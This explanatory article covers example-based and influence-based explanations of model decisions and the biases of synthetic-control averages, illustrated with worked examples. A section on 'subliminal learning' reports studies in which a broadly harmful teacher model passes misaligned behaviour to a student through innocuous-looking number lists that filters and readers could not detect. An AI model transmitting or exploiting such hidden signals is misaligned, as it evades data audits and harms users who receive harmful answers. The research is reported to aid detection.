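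## Do the weights show which training cases caused the decision?

The weights usually don't show this. A SimplEx weight describes where a trained model places a target case among other cases. To find which training cases caused the decision, an analyst needs to know their influence, meaning how the output would change if someone removed, relabelled or reweighted a training case before training. That requires retraining the model or estimating the result of retraining.

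A demonstration by Crabbé and colleagues shows that a case can receive weight without having influenced the model. They trained a risk model on American prostate cancer patients, then imagined a British doctor who wants to understand its predictions through British patients. The doctor's corpus holds 1,000 people from a British programme. SimplEx gives them weights even though the model trained on none of them. One of them could receive 66% of the weight for some target, yet the model would be exactly the same without that person's record.

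If Bill was in the training data, he had some effect on the model, but his 66% weight does not measure that effect. The prostate cancer network was trained on 35,700 patients and is small enough that an auditor with the data could retrain it without Bill. Joe's prediction would probably barely change, because thousands of similar patients would remain.

### Four labels

A training case's contribution to a prediction can differ from the effect of removing that case. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training labels, which are 10, 10, 10 and 30, so it predicts 15 for everyone. The last case has a weight of 0.25 and contributes 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, half of the prediction. If we remove it and retrain, the model predicts 10. The prediction falls by 5 rather than 7.5 because the weights of the other three cases rise from 0.25 to one third each.

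Each case labelled 10 contributes +2.5 to the prediction, but removing one raises the prediction from 15 to 16.7. A case can therefore make a positive contribution and still lower the prediction. A case labelled 15 would also contribute to the mean, but removing it would not change the prediction.

For a linear regression, including a ridge regression with a fixed penalty, there is a standard formula for how much the prediction falls when we remove case *i*:

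$$\text{fall} = w_i \times \frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the case's weight in the target's prediction, $e_i$ is its label minus the model's prediction for it, and $h_i$ is its weight in its own prediction. For the last case, this gives 0.25 × 15 / 0.75 = 5. Removing a case has a large effect only if the case has both substantial weight and a label far from the model's prediction. As with representer points, a textbook case like Bill may have very little effect.

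### When a weight is also an effect

The 0.25 does measure one kind of influence. If the last label were 31 instead of 30, the prediction would rise by exactly 0.25. This holds whenever the prediction is a weighted sum of labels, $\hat y = \sum_i w_i y_i$, and the weights do not depend on the labels. In a ridge regression with a fixed penalty, for instance, the weights depend only on the features.

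The same reasoning applies to synthetic control, although this is an inference from its formula. The weights for West Germany come from data before reunification, so if Austria's GDP per head in 2000 had been 100 dollars higher, the estimate for that year would have been 42 dollars higher. Austria's weight alone doesn't show the effect of removing it from the donor pool, because the fitting would then choose new weights for the other countries.

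Many methods produce weights that do depend on the labels. Knaus (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes*, uses the name smoother for any method that predicts by weighting observed outcomes, and explicitly allows the outcomes to affect the weights. His examples include regression trees, random forests, boosted trees and even ridge regression, if the analyst uses the data to choose the penalty. For these methods, changing a label has two effects. It changes the number that the weight multiplies, and it can change all the weights:

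$$\frac{d\hat y}{dy_i} = w_i + \sum_j y_j \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial y_i}.$$

Treating a case's weight as its effect ignores the sum on the right. The error can be large for trees, where weights jump instead of changing smoothly. For example, suppose a tree limited to one split is trained on four past cases with feature values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels 0, 6, 9 and 9. The best split separates the first case from the rest, so a target with a feature value of 2 gets the average of 6, 9 and 9, which is 8, and the first case gets a weight of zero.

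If the first label rises from 0 to 4, the tree fits better by separating the first two cases from the last two. The target's prediction then drops from 8 to 5, the average of 4 and 6. The first case had no weight in the original prediction, yet raising its label lowered the prediction by 3.

Neural networks have the same problem. The ridge weights that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recover from a network are valid only if its earlier layers are held fixed, so they show how changing a label would affect the prediction if only the last layer changed. In real training, the labels also shape the earlier layers, which produce the latent representation that determines which cases count as similar.

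### Estimating the effect of removing a case

Retraining a model once for every training case usually takes too much computation. An influence function uses the trained model to estimate what retraining would produce. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Imagine that every training case has an importance of 1, which multiplies its error during training. Removing a case means lowering its importance to 0. The influence function is the slope of the model's output as we begin to lower it, and the estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate all the way down. For a model trained until its average error on *n* cases can fall no further, the estimated change from removing case *i* is

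$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{target}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, g_i .$$

The gradient $g_i$ gives how the error on case *i* changes with each model parameter, and $g_{\text{target}}$ does the same for the output we want to explain. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. In directions where the error curves gently, a small push moves the parameters a long way.

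In the four-label example, the only parameter is the prediction itself. If we measure error as half the squared difference, the gradient for the last case is 15 − 30 = −15, and the other two terms each equal 1. The estimated change is −15/4 = −3.75, but the true change is −5. The estimate is poor because removing one case in four changes the data too much for the slope at the original fit to be accurate. With *n* cases, the true change is the gap between label and mean divided by *n* − 1, and the estimate is the same gap divided by *n*, so with a thousand cases they differ by only 0.1%.

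More data does not solve the problem for neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, which it rarely does, and that the usual mathematical fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removal. The Hessian is also too large to use directly, since for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion rows and a billion columns, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC does so one layer at a time, and TRAK first compresses the gradients by random projection.

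### Retraining on random subsets

Influence estimates predict the effects of retraining, so researchers can test them by retraining the model. This is an advantage over SimplEx weights, for which the mathematics partly guarantees a close fit.

In 2022, Andrew Ilyas and others proposed training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a simple formula, called a datamodel, that predicts a model's output for one target from the list of cases in its subset. The usual datamodel is linear and gives each training case a number for how much its presence adds to the output. With the four labels and subsets of two, models trained with the last case predict 20 on average and models trained without it predict 10, so the datamodel gives that case a value of 10. This is twice the effect of removing the case from the full set, because the case makes up half of a subset but only a quarter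 of the full set.

| For the case labelled 30 | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight in the prediction | 0.25 |
| Contribution to the prediction | 7.5 |
| Rise in the prediction if its label rises by 1 | 0.25 |
| Fall in the prediction if we remove it and retrain | 5 |
| Influence-function estimate of that fall | 3.75 |
| Its value in a datamodel fitted on subsets of two | 10 |

None of these numbers is wrong, but anyone who says the case "accounts for" part of the decision has to say which number they mean.

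The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it for a given target as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of cases.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output for the target, such as its error there.
3. Predict each of those outputs from the attribution method's scores, without using the retrained models.
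4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means that the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. The size of the predictions doesn't affect the score. This helps TRAK and EK-FAC, whose predictions Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale to plot them on the same graph as the real results.

The paper's own method, MAGIC, computes the slope exactly by working backwards through the training run. It starts from how the final parameters affect the output, goes back through the updates one at a time, and adds up what each case contributed at every step. The paper also fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the choice of cases can change the result.

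MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a random 1% of the training images left out each time. Earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions and example answers, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

This is strong evidence that the effect of training data on a single decision is predictable, at least for small changes to the data. Accuracy fell as more data was left out, up to 20%, because the slope predicts less accurately further from the full training set. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test checks sums of many estimates. A score of 0.96 would be hard to reach if the estimates for most images were bad, but it doesn't show that the estimate for any particular image is good.

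Explaining each decision with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. This takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and would be impractical for a large language model. MAGIC also requires that small changes in the data change the trained model smoothly, which is often not the case with standard training. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used before that.

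### Must the scores add up to the prediction?

Crabbé and colleagues accept that influence-function scores describe what a model would have predicted without certain examples. But they argue that the scores are an incomplete explanation of the actual prediction, because it is unclear how to rebuild that prediction from them.

The objection holds for the four labels. Removing the last case lowers the prediction by 5, and removing any of the others raises it by 5/3. These effects sum to zero, so adding them up doesn't recover the prediction of 15. It is therefore unsurprising that weights proportional to influence did badly when Crabbé and colleagues used them to reconstruct latent representations.

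But influence scores are meant to estimate how a different training set would change the model's output, not to rebuild that output. Ilyas and Engstrom's formula takes the actual output as its starting point. An auditor already knows the output, so reproducing it reveals nothing new about the model's training. This argument is an inference from the stated aim of attribution, since Ilyas and Engstrom do not discuss SimplEx.

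The same reply is a reason not to use influence scores for SimplEx's purpose. A doctor who wants to know how the model sees Joe, and whether familiar patients are good comparisons for him, gains little from learning which of 35,700 other patients changed his score by a thousandth. But if the hospital discovers that one clinic recorded deaths wrongly, it needs to know which predictions those records affected, and it can't learn that from SimplEx weights.

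### Language models

Tests on language models in 2026 gave mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They chose a rule of English grammar or a fact, then trained one model on all the text and another on the text without any sentence showing that rule or fact. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right. An attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for those questions.

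For the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", although for reflexives BM25, a simple search method that counts shared words, found sentences of the right kind every time. These percentages come from comparing each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on a wrong one, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

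Many of the sentences that did not qualify were still related to the question. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

Some of these may not be mistakes. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that joined the two names, and many that mentioned only one, the share of supported facts that the Wikipedia model knew fell by only about three percentage points, from 20.5%. The model evidently learned or guessed many facts from less direct evidence. Other results do look like artefacts, such as the high ranking of very short fragments like a city and a date, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to how they rescaled the scores. They also trained only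 one model for each setting.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on documents about invented functions and sorting rules. Because both were made up, the model could only have learned the answers from those documents.

With one document per function, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty differently worded documents per function, it found fewer than 10% of the right documents, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

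Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to a factor in the usual gradient formula that shrinks a word's gradient as the model becomes more confident of that word. If the model gives a word a 99% probability, the factor is 0.01. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore hardly count, and averaging over a whole document reduces their influence further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

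They also tested the repair by retraining the model on an existing benchmark of real facts. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much factual accuracy it lost. A bigger loss means the method had found documents that mattered more, so this test is better evidence than a list of documents that look right. With the largest deletion, correcting the gradient raised the accuracy loss for TRAK from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, making both changes raised it from 30% to 46%.

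Yu and colleagues also tested a method that ranks documents by how similar their representations in the model's last layer are to the question's, and it did poorly throughout. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that in earlier tests of fact-tracing, simple searches for shared words or similar representations often beat attribution methods, because the right documents shared words with the question. Once the test removed that clue, the attribution methods did consistently better. Neither study tested SimplEx, but it draws its weights from the same kind of last-layer representation, so it would be unsafe to assume that its highest-weighted cases are the ones that led to the model's answer.

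This matters because developers are starting to build retrieval into their models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a model designed to trace its output to input words, human-readable concepts and training data. They propose that a user diagnose a bad output, retrieve similar training data, and correct the behaviour. Similar data may help the user understand the problem, but similarity alone does not show that removing the data would have prevented it.

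There is little direct evidence for larger models, because retraining them takes too much compute. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) worked with models of up to 32 billion parameters. At that size, a single training example's gradient takes up about 62 gigabytes, which they compressed to about 116 kilobytes. They checked the compressed scores against retraining on GPT-2, but on the larger models they checked only whether the scores agreed with EK-FAC's.

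They defend this substitute with tests on GPT-2, where the versions that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also predicted the results of retraining better. The rank correlation was 0.95 or 0.84, depending on how they measured agreement. This supports their compression but does not show that EK-FAC itself is accurate for a model with 32 billion parameters. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining only weakly.

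### Causes that look nothing like the decision

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that training data can give a model a trait with no visible connection to the data. The full study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The training cases most similar to a decision therefore may not be the ones that caused it, although they seem likely to be, which is part of the appeal of explaining decisions by similar cases.

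In one experiment, researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. A filter removed anything except numbers and punctuation. The researchers fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

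More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and they also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of harmless teachers.

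Neither people nor the models could detect the trait in the numbers. When Cloud and colleagues put the same lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change. The effect also largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. They explain this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates it on any data will not move against that step, and will almost always move partly in the same direction.

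Suppose an auditor asks why the student prefers owls and searches a corpus of ordinary text for the most similar past cases. The search would presumably return sentences about owls and favourite animals. The original model could have learned from those sentences too, and it named the owl only 12% of the time, so they cannot explain the change. The lists of numbers can explain it, but they look nothing like the question. Cloud and colleagues did not test explanation methods, so applying their result here is an inference. The lists and the question could conceivably be close in latent space, even though no reader would see a resemblance.

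Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. It also notes that the most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that OpenAI does not disclose how the service works. Cloud and colleagues, however, produced a version of the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Even if the effect is confined to some kinds of training, an auditor who doesn't know how a company trained its model can't rule it out.

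Influence methods do not rely on visible resemblance, so they might find the responsible numbers where a search for similar cases fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models of one to seven billion parameters, with three animals for each model. They ranked the number lists by estimated influence, divided them into tenths, and trained a separate student on each tenth. If the ranking is right, the students trained on the top tenth should show the preference most strongly.

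Ranking whole lists gave unreliable results. EK-FAC worked well in some cases, such as a Qwen model's preference for dogs, where the top-ranked 30% of lists were enough to produce the full effect. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, it did no better than chance.

Ranking individual tokens worked better. The gap between students trained on the top and bottom tenths ranged from a quarter of the full effect of training to slightly more than all of it. A rival method usually did better still, but it requires access to teachers with different favourite animals, because it finds the places where they would have written different numbers.

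Even a correct answer here would be a poor explanation for a person. It would consist of certain digits in certain lists, and a reader could not learn from them why the model prefers dogs.

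## When does a well-fitting average of cases give the wrong answer?

An average of cases can match a target's characteristics exactly and still predict the wrong outcome. If risk rises slowly at first and then steeply as the measurements increase, a patient who is halfway between two others on every measurement does not have a risk halfway between theirs. Abadie warns that large errors of this kind can go unnoticed under "the illusion of perfect fit".

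### Two parts of the error

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the error of a weighted average into two parts. Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023), in *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, restated the result for medical data. Let $f(x)$ be the outcome to expect for a case with characteristics *x*, leaving chance aside. If the target has characteristics *x* and the cases have characteristics $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, then

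$$\underbrace{f(x)-\sum_i w_i f(x_i)}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{f(x)-f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)}_{\text{extrapolation bias}}+\underbrace{f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)-\sum_i w_i f(x_i)}_{\text{interpolation bias}}.$$

The term that appears twice on the right, $f(\sum_i w_i x_i)$, is the outcome of an imaginary case whose characteristics are the weighted average of the past cases' characteristics. Extrapolation bias is the gap between the target's outcome and the imaginary case's outcome. If the weighted average matches the target's characteristics exactly, the gap is zero.

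Interpolation bias is the gap between the imaginary case's outcome and the average of the real cases' outcomes. It depends on how *f* curves between the cases, so an exact match does not reduce it, and only a linear *f* guarantees that it is zero.

Kellogg and colleagues also give an upper limit for each bias. Suppose the outcome changes by at most *c* for each unit of distance between cases. Extrapolation bias is then at most *c* times the residual. If the match is exact, interpolation bias is at most *c* times the weighted average distance between the target and the individual cases. Synthetic control minimises the residual and ignores the distances to individual cases. Nearest-neighbour matching, which gives equal weight to the few closest cases, keeps those distances short but can leave a large residual.

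### An exponential example

Suppose the outcome is $e^x$, an illustration Curth and colleagues use (the numbers here are new). The target has $x = 1$, so its true outcome is 2.72. The corpus has one case at $x = 0$, with an outcome of 1, and one at $x = 2$, with an outcome of 7.39. Weighting the two cases equally matches the target's $x$ exactly, but their average outcome is 4.19, 54% too high.

Now suppose the two cases are at 0.9 and 1.1. Equal weights again match the target exactly, so the residual is again zero. The outcomes are 2.46 and 3.00, and their average is only about 0.5% too high. We can't tell the bad average from the good one by the residual, but we can by the average distance from the target to the cases, which is 1 for the bad average and 0.1 for the good one.

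The cases are ten times closer and the error is about a hundred times smaller. For a smooth curve and an exact match, the interpolation bias is roughly half the curve's second derivative at the target times the weighted average squared distance from the cases to the target. So the average of the cases' outcomes is too high where the curve bends upwards, as here, and too low where it bends downwards.

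Engelbrektson (2021) writes in an undergraduate thesis, *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it*, that synthetic control makes the weighted average of the cases similar to the target. When outcomes are not linear, the individual cases also need to be similar to the target before they are averaged.

### Which averages are safe for a model?

Neither Kellogg and colleagues nor Curth and colleagues discuss explanations of models, so applying their decomposition to SimplEx is an inference. The answer depends on which quantity the reader averages.

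The model's last step is linear, so interpolation bias is zero for its raw scores. Only extrapolation bias remains, and the bound that Crabbé and colleagues prove on the output error has the same form as the one in Kellogg and colleagues.

The softmax is nonlinear, which is why averaging Bill's and Max's probabilities gave the wrong figure earlier. For example, suppose two corpus patients have raw scores of 0 and 4, measured as the score for death minus the score for survival. Weighting them equally gives a score of 2, which is a probability of death of 0.88. The patients' own probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. The difference of 0.14 is interpolation bias.

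The distortion can be larger in relative terms when the outcome is rare. Scores of −6 and −2 correspond to risks of 0.2% and 11.9%, which average 6.1%. The average score of −4 corresponds to a risk of 1.8%, so a reader who averages the risks would get more than three times the model's own figure. Software can avoid this by averaging the scores first and then converting the result to a risk.

Such a conversion doesn't help a doctor who looks at patients' outcomes. Suppose the model is well calibrated, so that 88% of patients given a 0.88 probability of death die. In large groups, half of the patients with a score of 0 die, as do 98% of those with a score of 4. An equal mix of the two groups exactly matches the target's score of 2, but its death rate is 74%, compared with 88% for patients like the target. A doctor who estimates the target's risk by counting deaths in the mix will therefore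 get a number that is too low, even though the model is right.

A good fit offers even less protection against error for outcomes the model was not trained to predict, such as side effects or the cost of treatment. Training shapes the latent representation so that a linear function of it predicts death, but this gives no reason to expect that costs are also linear in it.

Averaging the patients' features fails too, because the steps that produce the latent representation are not linear. Suppose one of the network's internal numbers is the square of a patient's distance from a healthy weight. Two patients who are 1 and 3 units overweight have internal values of 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging their features gives 2 units overweight, but a target with an internal value of 5 is about 2.2 units from a healthy weight and could be underweight.

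### Survival times

To predict how long a patient will live, medical statisticians often use accelerated failure time models, in which the logarithm of survival time is linear in the patient's characteristics. Survival time itself is then an exponential function of those characteristics, as in the example above. Curth and colleagues show that, under these models, a synthetic control that matches the patient exactly will overestimate the expected survival time.

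The obvious fix is to average the logarithms of the survival times and convert the result back to years. Suppose the weights are 66% on a patient who lived two years and 34% on one who lived twelve. The ordinary average is 5.4 years, and the logarithmic average is 3.7 years. The logarithmic average can never be higher than the ordinary one, whatever the true relationship.

Under these models' assumptions, averaging the logarithms of survival times gives an unbiased estimate of the expected *logarithm* of survival time. Converted back into years, the estimate is usually lower than the expected survival time, because chance variation raises the mean of a skewed quantity and averaging several people removes part of that variation. Curth and colleagues note that which error is worse depends on the study. If the untreated patients were sicker to begin with, their survival times are already a low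 standard of comparison, and an underestimate would make the treatment look even better.

They tested the methods on records of 2,982 women with breast cancer from Rotterdam, of whom 2,091 had received neither chemotherapy nor hormone therapy. From these 2,091 they drew a target group of about 5% with better survival prospects than average, and used the rest as the corpus. Neither group had received these therapies, so a method that adjusts properly for the patients' characteristics should find the same survival in both.

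When the corpus contained close matches for the target patients, all the methods did about equally well. After Curth and colleagues deleted those matches, synthetic control tended to overestimate survival and the version with logarithms tended to underestimate it, as the theory predicts. Even so, ordinary synthetic control could predict individual survival times better than the nearest single patient did, although the nearest patient better reflected how survival times were spread across the group.

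The version with logarithms did substantially worse than ordinary synthetic control, possibly because survival in these patients does not follow an accelerated failure time model. The data were also incomplete. Only 50 to 70% of the patients had died within ten years, so Curth and colleagues had to use a rule of thumb for synthetic patients built partly from survivors.

### How far can a good fit be trusted?

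Economists have some protection that an explainer lacks, because they can match a country's past outcomes as well as its characteristics. In Engelbrektson's example, the outcome is the square of a single characteristic, which is 2 for the target and 1 and 3 for the two donors. Equal weights match the characteristic, but the donors' average outcome is 5 and the target's is 4. Weights of 62.5% and 37.5% match the outcome, but the donors' average characteristic is then 1.75 instead of 2. No weights match both, so an economist who checks both will see that something is wrong.

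Chance can hide the poor match that would warn of a wrong answer. Engelbrektson adds random errors of +1 to the target and to the donor at 1, and −1 to the donor at 3. The target's outcome becomes 5 and the donors' become 2 and 8, so equal weights now match everything perfectly. A long series of past outcomes makes such a coincidence less likely, which is why it matters that synthetic West Germany followed the real country for thirty years. Patients die only once, as Curth and colleagues point out, so a corpus of survival times has no earlier outcomes to match.

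Even with a series of past outcomes to match, a good fit doesn't reliably indicate a right answer. Kellogg and colleagues used the data from the Basque study to apply synthetic control to 13 other Spanish regions, pretending that terrorism had begun in each of them in 1970. The effect should be zero, so any gap between a region and its synthetic version after 1970 counts as error. The method fitted all 13 regions more closely in the 1960s than it fitted the Basque Country.

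Of the 13 Spanish regions, synthetic control fitted Andalusia and Cantabria best in the 1960s, with a typical gap of only $3 of GDP per head in Andalusia. After 1970, the typical error was $116 in Cantabria, one of the smallest, but $501 in Andalusia, the second largest. A close fit therefore did not guarantee a small error later. This evidence comes from one country, and each region has only a single history, but Kellogg and colleagues reached the same conclusion in simulations based on the same data.

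In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) ran simulations calibrated to data from Alaska. They conclude that researchers should not choose between versions of the method by how closely each one fits the data from before the event, though this is common practice.

A small SimplEx residual is even weaker evidence about a patient's prospects than the fits in these studies, because it involves no past outcomes.

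### When averaging is still better

A single similar case is not necessarily safer than an average. In the exponential example with cases at 0 and 2, the average is wrong by 1.47, while the case at 0 alone is wrong by 1.72 and the case at 2 alone by 4.67. Neither single case has interpolation bias, but each has an extrapolation bias larger than the error of the average.

In the Spanish data, synthetic control also had a smaller error than matching in most regions (8 of 13), and matching sometimes failed badly. No other region was much like Catalonia, so matching had an error of $1,351 there, compared with $252 for synthetic control.

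For the Basque Country, synthetic control and matching led to opposite conclusions about the economic effect of terrorism. Synthetic control used an average of 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid, which matched the region's GDP per head before terrorism with a typical error of $94, and estimated that the conflict cost $580 per person per year. Matching used equal parts of Catalonia and Cantabria, had a typical error of $782, and implied that terrorism had made the region *richer* by $331 per person per year. Although a close fit is not enough reason to trust an estimate, a fit as poor as the one from matching is a good reason to distrust it.

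The Rotterdam data also contain a case where matching and synthetic control gave similar results. In the raw records, women who received chemotherapy or hormone therapy died sooner than women who received neither, probably because only women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes were treated. When Curth and colleagues used either method to build comparison groups of similar patients, the treated women no longer seemed to die sooner, and there was some sign that treatment helped.

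### Combining the two methods

Since matching and synthetic control have opposite weaknesses, Kellogg and colleagues average their estimates:

$$\text{combined estimate} = \varphi \times \text{matching} + (1-\varphi) \times \text{synthetic control}.$$

The number φ lies between 0 and 1. They choose it, along with the number of matched cases, by testing forecasts on years before the event:

1. Fit both methods on the years 1960 to 1964 and forecast 1965.
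2. Add one year to the data and forecast the next, until the forecast for 1969.
3. Keep the φ and the number of matches that give the smallest average squared error over these five forecasts.

The forecasts should favour matching when a region has a close neighbour and the relationship is curved, and synthetic control when it has no close neighbour. For the Basque Country, the procedure set φ to 0, which is pure synthetic control.

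The table gives the typical yearly error after 1970 in dollars of GDP per head, for four of the regions and for the average of all 13.

| Region | Synthetic control | Matching | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | 259 | 174 | 171 |
| Castile-La Mancha | 378 | 328 | 271 |
| Navarre | 230 | 1,034 | 230 |
| Catalonia | 252 | 1,351 | 268 |
| Average of 13 | 289 | 496 | 261 |

The combination beat synthetic control in seven regions, tied in one and lost in five, never by more than $16. Using it therefore risks little, although its average gain over synthetic control is only about 10%. A related approach, which penalises distant cases while fitting the weights, did slightly worse than ordinary synthetic control in one version and much worse in another.

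The procedure for choosing φ can also fail. In Castile-La Mancha, the best possible settings would have cut the error from $271 to $87, but the forecast-based procedure did not find them. In Navarre, no setting would have helped. The combined list of cases can be longer than either list alone, which makes the explanation harder to read.

Adding matches to SimplEx would only do harm when the goal is to reproduce a model's raw score, because there is no interpolation bias to remove and the residual would grow. But it could help a doctor who wants to use the patients' real outcomes. A corpus of patients has no earlier years on which to test forecasts. For their own method, Curth and colleagues suggest instead holding out some untreated patients, predicting their known outcomes from the others, and keeping the settings that give the best predictions. An auditor could choose φ in the same way,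 though this is an inference, and none of these studies tests it on explanations.

### Limiting how distant a case may be

A stricter remedy is to exclude distant cases before fitting any weights. In *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (Che, Meng and Miratrix, 2024), the researcher first sets a limit, called a caliper, on how much two comparable cases may differ on each characteristic, such as 12.5 years for age. For each treated person, the method keeps every untreated person who falls within all the limits, then fits synthetic control weights to those people.

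With cases at 0, 0.9, 1.1 and 2, a target at 1 and a caliper of 0.5, only the cases at 0.9 and 1.1 can receive weight, so the error of 54% cannot occur. In general, Che and colleagues show that the worst possible bias is proportional to the width of the caliper. If the weights also match the target exactly, they remove the linear part of the error, and the remaining error shrinks faster than the caliper does. By the squared-distance rule, halving the caliper cuts this remaining error to roughly a quarter. The researcher rarely knows how fast the outcome can change with distance, so these results do not give a bound in years of life or dollars.

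The main drawback of a caliper is that some people have nobody within it. Dropping these people changes the question, because the answer then covers only people with close comparisons. Che and colleagues instead widen the caliper for each such person until it reaches at least the nearest case, and record how wide it had to be. Readers can then see which comparisons are poor and check whether the result changes without them.

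A narrow caliper also leaves fewer cases to average, so chance affects the result more. Che and colleagues argue that, for a single treated person, using more than four or five comparison cases reduces this effect only a little further, which favours narrow calipers when data are plentiful.

Having many characteristics is a harder problem, because cases that agree on a few measurements rarely agree on many. In simulations on three standard test problems, the caliper method tended to do better than simpler forms of matching. It came close to the best machine-learning methods on the problems with four and six characteristics, but matching methods did worse by comparison as the number of characteristics grew. Che and colleagues also point out that a local method cannot use a trend even when it continues beyond the nearby cases.

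Applying a caliper to SimplEx is again an inference. An auditor could exclude corpus patients whose latent representations are too far from Joe's, but each representation is fifty unnamed numbers, so it would be hard to say what "too far" means. Che and colleagues insist that people should be able to understand the distance, which suggests setting limits on features such as age and tumour stage instead. These limits would protect a doctor who averages the patients' features or outcomes. They would also remove patients whom the model treats as similar for reasons the doctor does not expect, and those patients may be the most informative part of the explanation.

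Limiting how far the cases' raw scores can be from the target's is easier to justify if the reader will see probabilities. With patients at scores of 1 and 3 instead of 0 and 4, the average of the two probabilities is 0.84, while the correct value is 0.88. The limit leaves a smaller corpus for each target, so the residual is usually larger.

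## Can different cases explain the same decision equally well?

Two lists with no patient in common can both reproduce a model's representation of Joe exactly, and therefore its score for him. When the target lies inside the convex hull of the corpus, infinitely many sets of weights usually reproduce it exactly. When it lies outside, one set of weights usually comes closest, but which one depends on how we measure distance.

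### Four patients around one target

Suppose a model's latent representation has only two numbers, and the target patient is at (0, 0). The corpus has four patients: Rosa at (1, 0), Karl at (−1, 0), Nina at (0, 1) and Omar at (0, −1). The target is halfway between Rosa and Karl, and also halfway between Nina and Omar, so an equal mix of either pair reproduces it exactly. An equal mix of all four does too.

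Let the model's score, death minus survival, be twice each patient's first number. Rosa has a score of 2, which means an 88% probability of death, and Karl has −2, or 12%. Nina, Omar and the target all have 0, or 50%. Suppose Karl survived and the other three corpus patients died.

| Explanation | Residual | Average score | Weighted share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% Rosa, 50% Karl | 0 | 0 | 50% |
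| 50% Nina, 50% Omar | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% each | 0 | 0 | 75% |

Because the last layer is linear, weights that reproduce the representation always reproduce the score, so checking the score can't help us choose between the rows. SimplEx's feature scores can't help either, since their weighted total is one for any exact fit. But the choice changes the outcomes a doctor reads about, since only one of Rosa and Karl died, while Nina and Omar both did.

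These three are only examples. Abadie points out that if two sets of weights fit equally well, any mix of them does too, so there is either one best solution or infinitely many.

The same problem arises when the target is off-centre. If the target moves to (0.2, 0.1), no pair of patients matches it any more, but two groups of three do. One is 55% Rosa, 35% Karl and 10% Nina. The other is 20% Rosa, 45% Nina and 35% Omar. Every other exact solution is a mix of these two, so Rosa's weight can range from 20% to 55%, Nina's from 10% to 45%, and Karl's and Omar's each from zero to 35%.

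An auditor could report such ranges next to the weights, since a routine linear program can find the smallest and largest possible weight for a case. Here the ranges would show that every exact explanation from this corpus must include Rosa and Nina, but that Karl and Omar are optional. This proposal is an inference from the geometry.

### When is there only one best answer?

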